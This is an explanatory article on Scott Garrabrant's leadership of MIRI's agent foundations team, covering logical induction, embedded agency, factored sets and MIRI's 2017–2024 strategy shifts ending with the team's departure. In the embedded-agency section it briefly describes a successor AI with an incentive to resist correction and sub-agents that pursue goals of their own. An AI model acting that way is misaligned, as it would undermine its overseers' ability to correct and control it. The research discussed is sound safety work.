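# Scott Garrabrant and the end of MIRI's agent foundations team

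## MIRI, agent foundations and Garrabrant's place in the team

Scott Garrabrant is a mathematician who led the agent foundations team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. He joined in December 2015. Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen followed in 2017, and the team stayed small. In June 2024 MIRI announced that Garrabrant and his colleagues would leave at the end of the month to work as independent researchers.

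MIRI, formerly called the Singularity Institute, was founded in 2000. Its researchers, chiefly co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, at first wanted to build a superhuman AI as fast as they could, because they thought it would work out what was good and then do it. Within a few years they had abandoned that theory. A machine can be extremely intelligent and still pursue goals that nobody would endorse, so someone has to get the goals right beforehand. Researchers now call making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend the "alignment problem".

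Nate Soares, a former Google engineer, became MIRI's executive director in June 2015, a few months before the institute hired Garrabrant. In *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, he argued that people can only give an AI system objectives that approximate what they want. If those objectives leave something out, the system's incentives will probably conflict with human ones, perhaps catastrophically, and a system much more intelligent than people would have a decisive advantage in the conflict. Soares thought smarter-than-human AI could be 15 years away or 150, a range wide enough to make slow basic research look like a reasonable bet.

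Agent foundations is basic mathematical and conceptual research on what agents are and how they reason, decide, and trust other agents or their own successors. An agent, roughly, is anything that acts in pursuit of goals. Most of the output is definitions, theorems and essays, and very little of the work involves training AI models. As late as January 2021, MIRI described its work on its home page as "foundational mathematical research" meant to give smarter-than-human AI a positive impact.

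### An agent and its successor

One question gives the flavour of the field: when can an agent trust a successor that it cannot predict in detail?

An AI system that is about to replace itself with an improved version cannot check all of the new version's future actions in advance. If it could predict everything a more capable successor would do, it would already be as capable as the successor, just as a chess player who could foresee a grandmaster's every move would already play like a grandmaster. So the system needs some general reason to think that its successor's actions will serve the same goals.

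MIRI's early researchers approached this problem with proof-based agents, idealised programs that take an action only after proving from a fixed set of mathematical axioms that it is acceptable. Suppose the agent and its successor use the same axioms and rules of proof, together called T. Ideally, the agent would reason that the successor acts only on what it has proved in T, that whatever T proves is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore be acceptable.

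The agent has to prove inside T that whatever T proves is true, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents this. With □φ standing for "T proves φ", Löb's theorem states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. If T could prove □φ → φ for every φ, it could prove it for a falsehood such as 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1. A consistent T therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true. It may be able to prove this about a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor would in turn need a still weaker one, and a long line of successors would reason worse and worse.

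People routinely hand work over to successors without running into Löb's theorem, which suggests that the fault lies in the model of reasoning. Agent foundations researchers try to find better models of this kind. They call this problem tiling because an agent that makes copies of itself would "tile" its environment with them, as John Wentworth's *The Plan* (2021) explains. Wentworth is an alignment researcher outside MIRI who works on similar questions.

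MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) credits Garrabrant with reorganising the whole research agenda in 2017 under four headings: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation (which included tiling) and subsystem alignment. MIRI had predicted that its public progress on robust delegation that year would rate 1 on a scale from 1 to 5, but later rated it 4, citing significant progress on tiling as one reason.

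### Who joined, and when

MIRI announced in September 2015 that it was hiring two more full-time researchers that year, Garrabrant and Mihály Bárász. It had just closed its largest fundraiser up to then, which raised $629,123 from 258 donors. In December MIRI reported that Garrabrant was joining the full-time research team that month.

Garrabrant had a doctorate in mathematics from UCLA. According to MIRI's staff list, *Our Team*, he had applied theoretical computer science to enumerative combinatorics, the mathematics of counting arrangements. Within about a year of arriving, he was the primary author of "Logical Induction" (2016), which gives a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

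Demski took longer to arrive. In 2016 MIRI reported that he had accepted a research fellowship, its term for a permanent full-time post, and would start in late 2016 or early 2017, after finishing his PhD in computer science at the University of Southern California. Its review of 2017 lists him among that year's hires. He was interested in the gaps in formal theories of rationality, particularly in what people are doing when they reason half-formally about mathematics.

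Eisenstat's start date is more certain, because MIRI (2017) announced on 31 March 2017 that he would join as a research fellow in the first two weeks of April. He had studied pure mathematics at the University of Waterloo and then worked at Google on building deep learning models automatically. He had also already worked with MIRI on decision theory and on how agents might reason about actions they do not take.

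Benson-Tilsen joined in June 2017, on leave from a doctoral programme in logic at UC Berkeley. He had already collaborated on "Logical Induction". According to MIRI, one of his interests was "reflectively stable decision making", which concerns whether an agent that examined its own way of making decisions would want to keep it. This is close to the successor question.

MIRI's staff list is useful for people's backgrounds and for the one joining date it gives, but it is poor evidence of what anybody's job was in a particular year. In December 2024, half a year after the team left, it still listed all four members as research staff and described Demski as "currently completing" the PhD he had been finishing in 2016.

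The notices of 2015 call Garrabrant only a researcher. Some time after early 2021, a MIRI staff member explaining online how the institute's leaders had spent their time mentioned in passing that he was research lead for agent foundations. The staff member wrote that Soares and Yudkowsky had worked since 2017 mostly on a separate and largely unpublished line of research, and had then dropped that too, while Garrabrant and others continued with agent foundations. The remark is informal, but it comes from inside the institute, and the writer had no obvious reason to inflate the title.

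### Garrabrant's three eras

In a December 2021 comment on Wentworth's post, Garrabrant divided the history of agent foundations at MIRI into an Eliezer era (2001 to 2013), a Benya era (2014 to 2016) and a Scott era (from 2017). The first two are named for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, a mathematician who joined the research team in 2014 and worked on agents that reason about future versions of themselves. Garrabrant wrote that almost all of the people changed between eras. He also estimated that over the previous decade MIRI had averaged about four agent foundations researchers whose work was public enough for outsiders to judge.

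The staffing dates fit a new era in 2017, though the boundaries between eras are less clear than Garrabrant's labels suggest. He counts 2016 as part of Fallenstein's era, but he spent that whole year at MIRI, and "Logical Induction" came out then. He names no era after Soares, who was the primary author of most of MIRI's technical agenda for agent foundations, including the overview that MIRI dates to 2014. MIRI announced Marcello Herreshoff's hiring together with Eisenstat's, but Herreshoff had already attended MIRI's first research workshop and worked on its early results about tiling.

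Garrabrant stressed the turnover in response to Wentworth, who had argued that MIRI was asking slightly wrong questions. Wentworth thought its researchers were mainly trying to design an AI with particular properties, such as values that stay stable when the system modifies itself, and that understanding agents in general came second. Tiling was one of his main examples. To Wentworth, agents that copy themselves look like a first model of evolution. Small errors in the copying would add mutation, and the model could then be checked against biology. MIRI had set the problem up as proof systems proving things about "successor" proof systems, and he thought nobody who wanted to understand evolution would start there.

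Garrabrant disagreed. He thought all three groups had been studying agency in general, meaning what is common to anything that pursues goals, whatever it is made of. He thought this happened because agency is a natural topic that people thinking along these lines tend to reach on their own. The groups shared hardly any members, so he did not think one had simply passed the subject on to the next.

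That argument is weaker than it looks, partly because of how Garrabrant says he came to write "Embedded Agency", his and Demski's introduction to the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. He started from the work of the Fallenstein years and tried to explain why someone would care about it. He saw this as describing a pattern that was already there, and perhaps it was. But a group that starts from its predecessors' papers has not arrived at their subject independently, even if all of those predecessors have left. Eisenstat and Benson-Tilsen had also worked with MIRI before it hired them.

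Proof-based agents decide what to do by deriving theorems from axioms, which no person, animal or neural network does. Garrabrant took MIRI's work on them as evidence that its researchers were studying agency in general. He argued that researchers who cared about one specific kind of machine would have rejected these models for being too unlike it. In his view, MIRI's researchers kept the models because they could prove things about them, and because one more tractable example would help them triangulate agency. Some critics drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that MIRI expected future AI to be built out of formal logic. Garrabrant allowed that early MIRI might have leaned towards single, unified agents and away from distributed ones, and he thought the Fallenstein years were the hardest of the three eras to fit to his claim.

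Wentworth agreed that a vision of general agency had been in the background all along and that proof-based models were a sensible way to assume little about what an agent is made of. He still doubted that a general theory had been the main aim for most of MIRI's history, since one could learn little from the models about something like a bacterium. Garrabrant then suggested that perhaps MIRI had concentrated more narrowly on reflective agents, which reason about themselves. He said the focus had been on reflection in 2014 and had moved towards embeddedness and later abstraction.

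The narrower description seems better, at least for the early years. The Löb problem arises only because an agent has to reason about a system as strong as its own, which a bacterium never has to do. People who wanted provable guarantees for an AI they hoped to design would also be likely to use unrealistic models, so MIRI's tolerance for such models does not settle which of the two aims came first. Garrabrant is a better witness for the years from 2017, because he could report his own thinking. He said that he sometimes stopped thinking about agents in general and focused on AI, and that this was usually a mistake. He and Wentworth also disagreed about what MIRI's slow progress implied about how difficult the field is, but each endorsed the other's research programme.

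### What the research lead was in charge of

"Scott era" is Garrabrant's own phrase, but the reorganised agenda of 2017 and the staff member's description both support it. He led the research in the sense that he decided how to divide up the problems and then, with Demski, explained the result to outsiders.

Garrabrant does not seem to have run the team as a single project with a single method. In the same exchange with Wentworth, he said that he, Eisenstat, Demski and Benson-Tilsen were not especially similar in how they did research, apart from their practice at working together.

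MIRI's staff list places Soares, Yudkowsky, chief executive Malo Bourgon and the heads of operations and finance under "Leadership", and gives Soares a central role in setting strategy. Garrabrant appears further down, among the research staff. Two months before MIRI announced the team's departure, Stewart (2024), in *April 2024 Newsletter*, reported that Bourgon had moved from chief operating officer to chief executive, that Soares had moved from chief executive to president, and that a new senior hire, Lisa Thiergart, was managing the research programme. Garrabrant may well have had informal influence, as senior people in small organisations usually do, but nothing in these records shows that he controlled a budget or had a deciding voice in MIRI's strategy.

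## What the team's published research shows

The team's papers are better evidence of who did what than MIRI's staff lists, because the papers list their authors and often include acknowledgments of people who helped.

### Logical induction

People can be unsure how a coin landed because they have not seen it, or unsure what the 87,653rd digit of π is because they have not worked it out. Thinking harder helps only with the digit. Ordinary probability theory does not allow doubt about the digit, because it requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is a 7, so a perfect reasoner would have to be equally sure of both.

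In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor tackled this problem by treating probabilities as prices. In their setup, a slow process proves theorems from fixed axioms and adds them to a list day by day, while a market sets a price on every statement in a formal language. A share in a statement is worth $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.60 represents a probability of 60%.

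The traders in this market are computer programs that read the prices and place orders. "Logical Induction" values a trader's holdings on a given day under every assignment of true and false that is still logically compatible with the list of proofs so far. A trader "exploits" the market if these valuations, taken over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit, so the trader can make unlimited profit while risking a bounded loss. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, where "efficiently computable" means that the trader's running time on day n is at most polynomial in n.

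Suppose a statement's price stays at $0.60 and its proof arrives on day 100. A trader buys one share a day. After 99 days it has spent $59.40, which is the most it can lose, since the shares could still turn out to be worthless. On day 100 each share becomes worth $1. The trader's 100 shares cost $60, so it has made $40, and it gains another $0.40 with every later purchase. Its profit has no limit, so the price in a logical inductor cannot stay at $0.60. If the proof took a million days, the possible loss would be about $600,000, which is still finite. If the statement had no proof, the possible loss would keep growing, and the trader would not count as exploiting the market.

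A market could pass this test by waiting for the proof and then raising the price to $1. But other traders bet on patterns. A simple program might write out a new theorem every day, each with a proof that takes far longer to find than the theorem takes to write down. A trader that detects the pattern can buy shares in the new theorems while they are cheap, limit how many unproved shares it holds, and collect when the proofs come in. To avoid exploitation, a logical inductor must price each theorem on the day it appears, long before its proof, and those first-day prices must approach $1 as the days go on. In the same way, it learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that a far-off digit of π is a 7, if there is no quick way to predict the digit.

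Some statements are about the market itself, such as one that is true exactly when its own price is below $0.50. If traders could buy whenever the price was below $0.50 and sell otherwise, no price would be stable. "Logical Induction" therefore requires each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so that a trader who buys at low prices and sells at high ones does neither at some price in between. The paper's algorithm combines all the efficiently computable traders, with limits on their losses, into a single trader, and searches each day for prices at which this trader gains almost nothing.

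A logical inductor also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. This is relevant to trusting a successor, where Löb's theorem blocks the obvious approach through proof. It is still far from a solution, because trusting one's own later beliefs about mathematics is easier than trusting what another agent will do.

"Logical Induction" describes its account as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm is far too slow to use, and it cannot concentrate on the questions that matter for a decision. There can also be no general, computable bound on how long its prices take to settle. If a program could calculate, for each provable statement, a day by which its price would be close enough to $1, checking the price on that day would show whether an arbitrary statement was provable. No algorithm can determine this for theories rich enough to describe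 computation.

Demski and Eisenstat are not among the five authors, but the acknowledgements list both, with eleven other people, for comments and discussions. Demski contributed more than this suggests. The authors used a framework from his 2012 paper on logical probability, and he had co-written two of the 2016 papers that led up to the result, all before he joined MIRI's staff. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) has the same five authors and presents the same criterion again, so it is easy to count the main result twice.

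### What Soares and Open Philanthropy made of it

In 2015 Soares had named five big open problems:

- reasoning well under logical uncertainty
- finding the best available decision, given a model of the world and a set of preferences
- learning about an environment from inside it
- working out what an agent's goals refer to in a realistic model of the world
- reasoning about smarter reasoners

He said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. In an online Q&A that MIRI held in October 2016, he said Garrabrant had "promptly" developed logical induction, which he considered serious progress on two of the five, perhaps three.

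Soares co-wrote the paper and ran the institute, which was in the middle of a fundraiser, so his opinion of the result's importance deserves somewhat less weight. His remark is better evidence of who made the discovery, because he credited Garrabrant despite being a co-author himself. Malo Bourgon, then MIRI's chief operating officer, added that Garrabrant had come up with the idea on his walk to work.

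Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from advanced AI, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research. According to MIRI, the foundation's reviewers were unimpressed by a set of preliminary results leading up to logical induction, and its research advisers doubted that logical uncertainty or decision theory would matter much for safety. The foundation gave the money anyway, partly because it was unsure of its own technical assessment, wanted a variety of approaches to the problem, and valued other things MIRI had done, such as helping to start a summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers.

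In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a much larger grant, $3.75 million over three years. One of its two main reasons was a very positive review of "Logical Induction" by a machine learning researcher it considered outstanding. The other was that it had by then made several more grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. The foundation wrote that its advisers' views, on balance, still left it sceptical of the research, but that it now had a stronger case for thinking the work had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

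Garrabrant's result probably helped bring in a good deal of money, but the funder still did not think the programme was likely to succeed. Part of the disagreement was about alignment in general, and a better theorem about logical uncertainty could not have settled that part. Soares said that he and Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, disagreed about how hard it would be to align an AI system without a principled theory of how it does its abstract reasoning.

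### Embedded agency

"Embedded Agency" mainly describes what nobody yet knew how to do. Demski and Garrabrant (2018) released the first part of the online series, *Embedded Agents*, on 29 October 2018, and a paper version early the next year. Demski is listed first on both.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game. He is outside the game, affects it only through a controller, and can hold all of it in his head. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same stuff, and has to reason about herself. Standard theories of rational action describe Alexei fairly well, and Demski and Garrabrant wanted an equally good theory of Emmy. They divided the problem into the four areas of Garrabrant's 2017 agenda, though they stressed that these overlap.

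**Decision theory** studies what it means for Emmy to choose. She will take only one action, so it is unclear what would have happened if she had taken another. Suppose she can take $5 or $10 and cares only about money. She searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If she finds a proof that taking the $5 brings more, she takes the $5. Otherwise, she takes the $10.

This sensible-looking procedure fails because of Löb's theorem. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If P were provable, Emmy would find the proof and take the $5. P would then be true, because she would get $5 and, in logic, an "if" statement about something that does not happen is automatically true. Emmy can follow this argument herself, so she can prove that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable, so if she searches long enough she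 will find the proof and take the $5.

**Embedded world-models** are models that fit inside an agent much smaller than the world. The usual Bayesian method starts with a collection of possible worlds and rules them out as evidence comes in, but Emmy cannot store even one complete, accurate candidate. This area also includes logical uncertainty, since a small agent cannot work out everything its beliefs imply. Logical induction therefore addressed part of one of the four areas.

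**Robust delegation** covers the successor problem and related ones. A more intelligent successor has to learn its goals from a maker that is slower, inconsistent and easy to manipulate. The successor should also let its maker correct it, even when it has an incentive to resist.

**Subsystem alignment** deals with conflicts inside an agent. An agent that wants to save the world might set up a sub-agent to make money, and the sub-agent might propose making money by wrecking the world. Such sub-agents can also arise by accident, because a search through a large enough space of programs may turn up one that pursues goals of its own.

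*Embedded Agency* calls itself an "informal survey", which seems right, since it solves none of the four problems and takes much of its material from other people. The reading list on MIRI's page for it includes three pieces that Demski wrote alone and four by Garrabrant. It also includes "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), which deals with trained systems that develop goals of their own. Evan Hubinger is the first of that paper's five authors and Garrabrant is the last. Eisenstat is not listed as an author of anything on the page.

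### From Cartesian frames to factored spaces

In 2020 Garrabrant published an online introduction to Cartesian frames, followed by a paper, *Cartesian Frames* (2021), with Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild. A Cartesian frame is a table in which the rows are an agent's options, the columns are the environment's options, and each cell is the resulting world. The same world can have many such tables, depending on where one draws the line between agent and environment, and the mathematics describes how the tables relate. Mathematicians already knew the underlying structure as Chu spaces.

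Garrabrant soon came to prefer finite factored sets to Cartesian frames. He introduced them in his single-author paper *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021). He thought they kept many of the frames' benefits and also captured a meaningful notion of time, which the frames mostly failed to do.

Factoring a set of possible outcomes means finding several questions such that every combination of answers fits exactly one outcome. Two bits have four possible outcomes. One way to factor this set is to ask what the first bit is and whether the two bits are equal.

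| Outcome | First bit (factor) | Bits equal? (factor) | Second bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | no | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | no | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | yes | 1 |

Garrabrant defines the history of a variable as the smallest set of factors that determines its value. The history of the first bit contains only the first bit. The history of the second bit contains both factors, because its value depends on the first bit and on whether the two match. One variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's, so the first bit comes before the second.

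The two bits themselves could also be taken as the factors, and then neither would come first. The choice of factors has to come from data. Suppose a machine sets the first bit to 1 in 70% of cases and then copies it, making a mistake 10% of the time. Whether the bits match is then independent of the first bit but not of the second. They match about 95% of the time when the second bit is 1 and about 79% of the time when it is 0.

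This is enough to recover the order if one assumes that independent variables share no factors. The second bit and the match together determine the first bit, so every factor in the first bit's history must be in the history of the second bit or of the match. The first bit is independent of the match, so all of its factors must be in the second bit's history. By the same argument, the second bit's history contains all of the match's factors. It is therefore strictly larger than the first bit's history, so the first bit comes before the second.

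Judea Pearl's methods for inferring causes from statistics start from a list of variables chosen in advance, and they have trouble when some variables completely determine others. Garrabrant wrote that after discovering logical induction, he and his colleagues had considered using Pearl's methods to find causal relations among logical facts. He now thought that approach had been doomed because so many logical facts determine one another. So the 2021 paper came at least partly from a problem left over from 2016.

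Factored sets did not solve that problem either. If the machine set the first bit to 1 exactly half the time, the match would be independent of each bit, and the argument above would put each bit before the other. Garrabrant expected such evenly balanced distributions to come up often in logical induction and did not know how to handle them. He also did not know whether any algorithm could always tell if an order in time follows from a set of independence facts. His central theorem applies only to finite sets.

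Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) reworked the theory in *Factored space models*, published that December, about six months after the team left MIRI. They were interested in describing one system at several levels of detail. For example, the temperature of a gas depends entirely on the energies of its particles. When some variables determine others in this way, a causal graph cannot in general represent all the independence relations correctly. Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that two variables draw on separate factors exactly when they are independent under every probability distribution that keeps the factors independent. This generalises a standard theorem about causal graphs.

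The paper's six authors are Garrabrant, Magdalena Wache, Matthias Mayer, Eisenstat, Leon Lang and Holger Dell, with the first three listed as equal contributors. Garrabrant and Eisenstat still gave MIRI as their affiliation, but that may only reflect where they did the work. This is the only one of these papers that Eisenstat co-wrote, though Garrabrant had thanked him and Benson-Tilsen for feedback on the 2021 paper. Demski is not in the 2021 acknowledgements or the 2024 author list. This suggests that factored sets were Garrabrant's own project, which he later developed with people mostly from outside the team.

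### Unpublished work

Bylines are a poor guide to how much each person contributed, because the group was small and talked constantly. They are an even poorer guide to work that nobody wrote up. MIRI began keeping much of its newer research private in 2018. Soares (2018) wrote that he had "stumbled across" a solution to the original version of the tiling problem, and that a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually", since he was not putting much time into writing papers. Two years earlier he had said that spending too long on write-ups was possibly one of MIRI's mistakes. A gap in the publication list is therefore weak evidence that little was happening, although outsiders had no way to credit results they could not see.

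None of the published results is a method for aligning a deployed AI system. Garrabrant and colleagues mentioned an interest in using factored spaces to interpret neural networks but did not develop the idea. Soares would not have counted this as a failure, because he thought such work was meant to clear up confusions so that later developers could see the problem properly. He called logical induction an interesting hint about how probabilistic reasoning in mathematics might work, but said it was not a full answer. Clearing up confusions is a reasonable aim for basic research, but it is hard to tell from the papers whether the team achieved it. A proof can be correct without helping anyone build a safer system, and whether these proofs will help depends on what future AI systems are like.

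## What MIRI said about the programme from 2017 to 2024

In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), MIRI said that by April 2017 its senior staff had shortened their timelines, meaning their estimates of how long it will take to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at more or less everything. This left less time for basic research to produce results that could make AGI safer. More money was going into the field, and leading companies had openly made AGI their goal. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, had also overtaken the best human professionals without any big new idea, so staff concluded that matching people at other things might take fewer breakthroughs than they had assumed.

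The change was modest. MIRI's researchers disagreed, and their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built AGI by 2035. But the change was enough to alter their priorities, because with less time, fewer slow projects would pay off and AGI was more likely to resemble existing machine learning systems. Soares planned to start some exploratory research in private, and he expected fewer new public results than in the two previous years. He predicted a progress rating of 2 out of 5 for logical uncertainty, which MIRI had rated 5 in both 2015 and 2016.

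### The 2017 programme

That December, MIRI (2017) asked donors to help it hire about ten more research staff over two years, mostly software engineers, while it continued to work on agent foundations. The fundraiser brought in $2.5 million. MIRI never gave the new 2017 programme a proper name and published almost nothing about its technical details.

Soares described the general idea a year later. Developers train most modern AI systems by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts the numbers inside a network to reduce its errors. Nobody designs the resulting reasoning, so it is hard to inspect. The 2017 programme looked for a different foundation, about as widely applicable as gradient descent, that would produce systems people could understand and direct. The ideas came from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares himself. The researchers built software to test their intuitions, much of it in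 Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic.

Soares thought the two programmes had a lot in common, since both were meant to clear up confusions about alignment. He wrote that people who were not excited by logical induction would probably not be excited by the new work either. The practical difference was in hiring. MIRI had only known how to speed up agent foundations by finding a rather unusual kind of mathematician, whereas it believed that good engineers from many backgrounds could speed up the 2017 programme. An institute with money to grow and a sense of urgency would naturally expand the 2017 programme. Agent foundations went on in parallel and, according to Soares, remained "a major focus".

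In 2018 MIRI also made its research "nondisclosed-by-default", so most results would stay inside the institute unless someone decided to release them. Soares's main worry was that insights about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, which he explained by comparing interval arithmetic with probability theory. In interval arithmetic, a computer keeps an upper and a lower bound for each number instead of a single approximation. This makes errors visible but does not make anything run faster, so there is no harm in sharing it. Probability theory cannot recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of the machine learning methods that can. Soares did not know which of the two MIRI's insights would resemble, and he thought it would be very difficult to tell in advance.

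Soares also said the policy would let researchers think more freely, because they would know their ideas would stay private. Researchers had reported shying away from promising ideas because they would first have to work out whether each one was dangerous. But he expected substantial drawbacks, since the policy would make it harder to recruit people, get useful criticism and persuade donors that the work was worth supporting.

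The main argument for secrecy is weaker if AGI is close, because a new theory of alignment would then have little time to influence how anyone builds AI. Soares recognised this but kept the policy, because MIRI's staff disagreed about how soon AGI would arrive and he did not want to rely on a policy that was safe only if it was close.

### What had "largely failed"

Soares wrote in 2018 that nobody involved expected the new research to fail soon. In December 2020 he wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Bourgon quoted him in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020). The phrase refers to the new research, though it is easy to mistake for a verdict on agent foundations.

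Soares was writing about the 2017 programme, which he identified as the unpublished research he had been most excited about and which tried to avoid relying on gradient descent. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) also specified that the institute was scaling back the research directions it had described in 2018. Bourgon covered agent foundations separately in his update, among the programmes that had been running in parallel. He named Garrabrant's Cartesian frames as one of the two most interesting pieces of MIRI's public work that year. The other was infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one is considering.

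The failure was still bad news for Garrabrant's team. Soares could not tell whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory, but he said that slow progress was part of the reason for losing hope. He had expected the 2017 programme to be easier to speed up than agent foundations. He and Yudkowsky did not return to the older work after the programme failed. Bourgon reported that MIRI's research leaders were still quite pessimistic about most of the alternatives. One option they were considering, making MIRI a home for many approaches to alignment, would have suited the team well.

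In 2021 and 2022 MIRI gave what it later called "smaller-scale support" to both programmes. For agent foundations, this meant that the team stayed the same size and MIRI did not try to expand it.

MIRI staff explained the team's position in online comments during those two years. According to one of them, Soares and Yudkowsky had thought agent foundations less promising since about the beginning of 2017, because it would be hard to finish by 2035. They still thought partial progress would probably be useful and that it was good for other people to continue, but they did not want to spend their own time on it.

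According to a comment from 2022, an idea with even a "tiny scrap of hope" was worth funding, at MIRI or elsewhere, and one with a significant amount of hope would become the focus of the whole institute. Several research directions were hopeful enough to fund, but none was hopeful enough to become that focus, so MIRI's researchers were following their own interests without the backing of the whole organisation.

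These remarks were informal, and Soares and Yudkowsky had not checked all of them. They are valuable mainly because people wrote them in 2022, when nobody had to justify ending the team. The attitude that would make ending it possible was already there. If MIRI's leaders only wanted such research to happen somewhere, they had no strong reason to keep it at MIRI.

### The case for putting policy first

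In October 2023 MIRI (2023) announced that Bourgon had become chief executive and that technical research was no longer its top priority. Soares wrote in the announcement that morale had been low in recent years and that he had not seen many hopeful paths, though growing public awareness of AI had opened some new political ones.

Bourgon made the full argument in January 2024, in a strategy update from MIRI (2024). It has roughly four premises:

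1. Smarter-than-human AI may be only a few years away, and rushing to build it will very likely kill everyone.
2. Alignment researchers are very unlikely to solve the problem in time. They have made little progress compared with what is needed, and that includes the researchers at MIRI.
3. Governments could prevent the disaster by agreeing to halt progress towards such systems. MIRI used to think this even less likely than a technical solution, but in 2023 politicians and the public took the danger more seriously than it had expected.
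4. A halt is still very unlikely, but every other plan MIRI knows of is less likely to work.

Bourgon concluded that policy should come first, along with the public communication needed to support it, and that research would probably be a lower priority.

His evidence for the third premise mostly showed that AI risk was getting attention. Yudkowsky's article calling for a shutdown of advanced AI development had been the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon had attended a forum at the US Senate where Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom. This is good evidence that politicians would listen, but much weaker evidence that they would agree to a halt. Bourgon acknowledged that they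 might not be receptive straight away, but thought the work could still lay foundations for a time when they were more alarmed.

The second premise matters most for agent foundations, and one reader challenged it in the comments under the update. The reader estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. Physicists in the late 1800s spent decades looking for the ether because they believed in absolute rest, and their problem must have looked very hard to them until Einstein dropped the idea. This is a fair point about how little anyone can infer from slow progress by a few people. It is a decent argument for continuing to pay for a small team, though it gives MIRI no reason to expect a breakthrough by any particular date.

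Bourgon's update also included a poll from the autumn of 2023, in which most of MIRI's researchers estimated how long it would be until AGI, as defined by an online forecasting site. The median was 9 years, and the mean was 14.6 because one person said 52. The majority said less than ten years. The median corresponds to about 2032, which is earlier than the 2017 estimates seem to imply.

Nine years is not obviously too short for theoretical work. Garrabrant had then been at MIRI for less time than that, and he had produced logical induction within about a year of arriving. The second premise therefore depends at least as much on how much research remains as on when AGI arrives, and the poll did not cover the remaining research.

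The purpose of a halt is to gain time, and slow basic research seems like an obvious use for it. Bourgon wrote that the staff's pessimism about alignment research applied if policy failed to give the field more time. But this did not help the team much because, according to a footnote to his update, Soares and Yudkowsky believed that people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence. They wanted humanity to enhance human intelligence first, for example by running human minds on computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. On that view, agent foundations would not be a good use of the next ten years even if a treaty succeeded. Others at MIRI were more hopeful, according to the same footnote.

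Another footnote, headed only "Lisa comments", contains a dissent. It is almost certainly by Lisa Thiergart, whom MIRI had hired to manage its research staff and whom Bourgon thanked for her thoughts on the post. She agreed that MIRI could contribute to policy in the short term, but thought it had more to offer through research in the longer term. She wanted more empirical researchers and more technical work that could support regulation, such as safety standards. She suggested drawing on MIRI's experience with agent foundations to produce theoretical frameworks for this purpose, though she was not asking for the team to carry on exactly as before.

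Near the end of the update, Bourgon wrote that MIRI was "of course" continuing its alignment research programmes and expanding the research team. This promise was consistent with his argument, since MIRI could prioritise policy over research and still employ a few mathematicians.

### April and June 2024

In the April 2024 newsletter, Stewart wrote that MIRI was continuing to support various technical research programmes, in almost the same words as the October announcement. Nothing in the newsletter suggested that the agent foundations team was about to leave. Stewart also reported that Thiergart and Peter Barnett were starting a technical governance team to research the technical side of regulation and international agreements. They hoped to have five to eight people by the end of the year.

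Stewart was probably repeating a standard, possibly outdated description of MIRI's work. The decision was very likely already under discussion, since Demski's *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) mentions a decision process that took up much of his research time in the first half of the year. The newsletter is therefore poor evidence that MIRI changed its mind suddenly between April and June.

In its June newsletter, MIRI announced that the agent foundations team, "including Scott Garrabrant and others", would leave at the end of the month and continue its work as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and "sponsored" the team. As AI advanced quickly, they had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes", and they had moved on to other priorities.

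MIRI's senior leaders had explored various alternatives, including giving the team a new focus and fiscal sponsorship, in which a nonprofit legally hosts a project that raises its own money and sets its own agenda. The sponsorship would have followed the model of MIRI's arrangement with AI Impacts, a research group. The leaders decided that parting ways "made the most sense". They praised the team's "stellar work" and its attempt at one of the most important problems facing humanity, and thanked its members for their many years at MIRI.

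MIRI gave no reason for rejecting either of these. Perhaps the researchers did not want a new focus, in which case the first option could not have worked. The second rejection is harder to explain, because under fiscal sponsorship outside donors would have paid for the team, and MIRI's leaders would not have needed to believe in the research. Their pessimism is a good reason to stop giving agent foundations money or attention, but a weaker reason to refuse to host people who could pay for themselves. MIRI may have doubted that the team could raise the money, wanted to avoid the administration, or preferred to be known for one clear message, all of which are compatible with the announcement.

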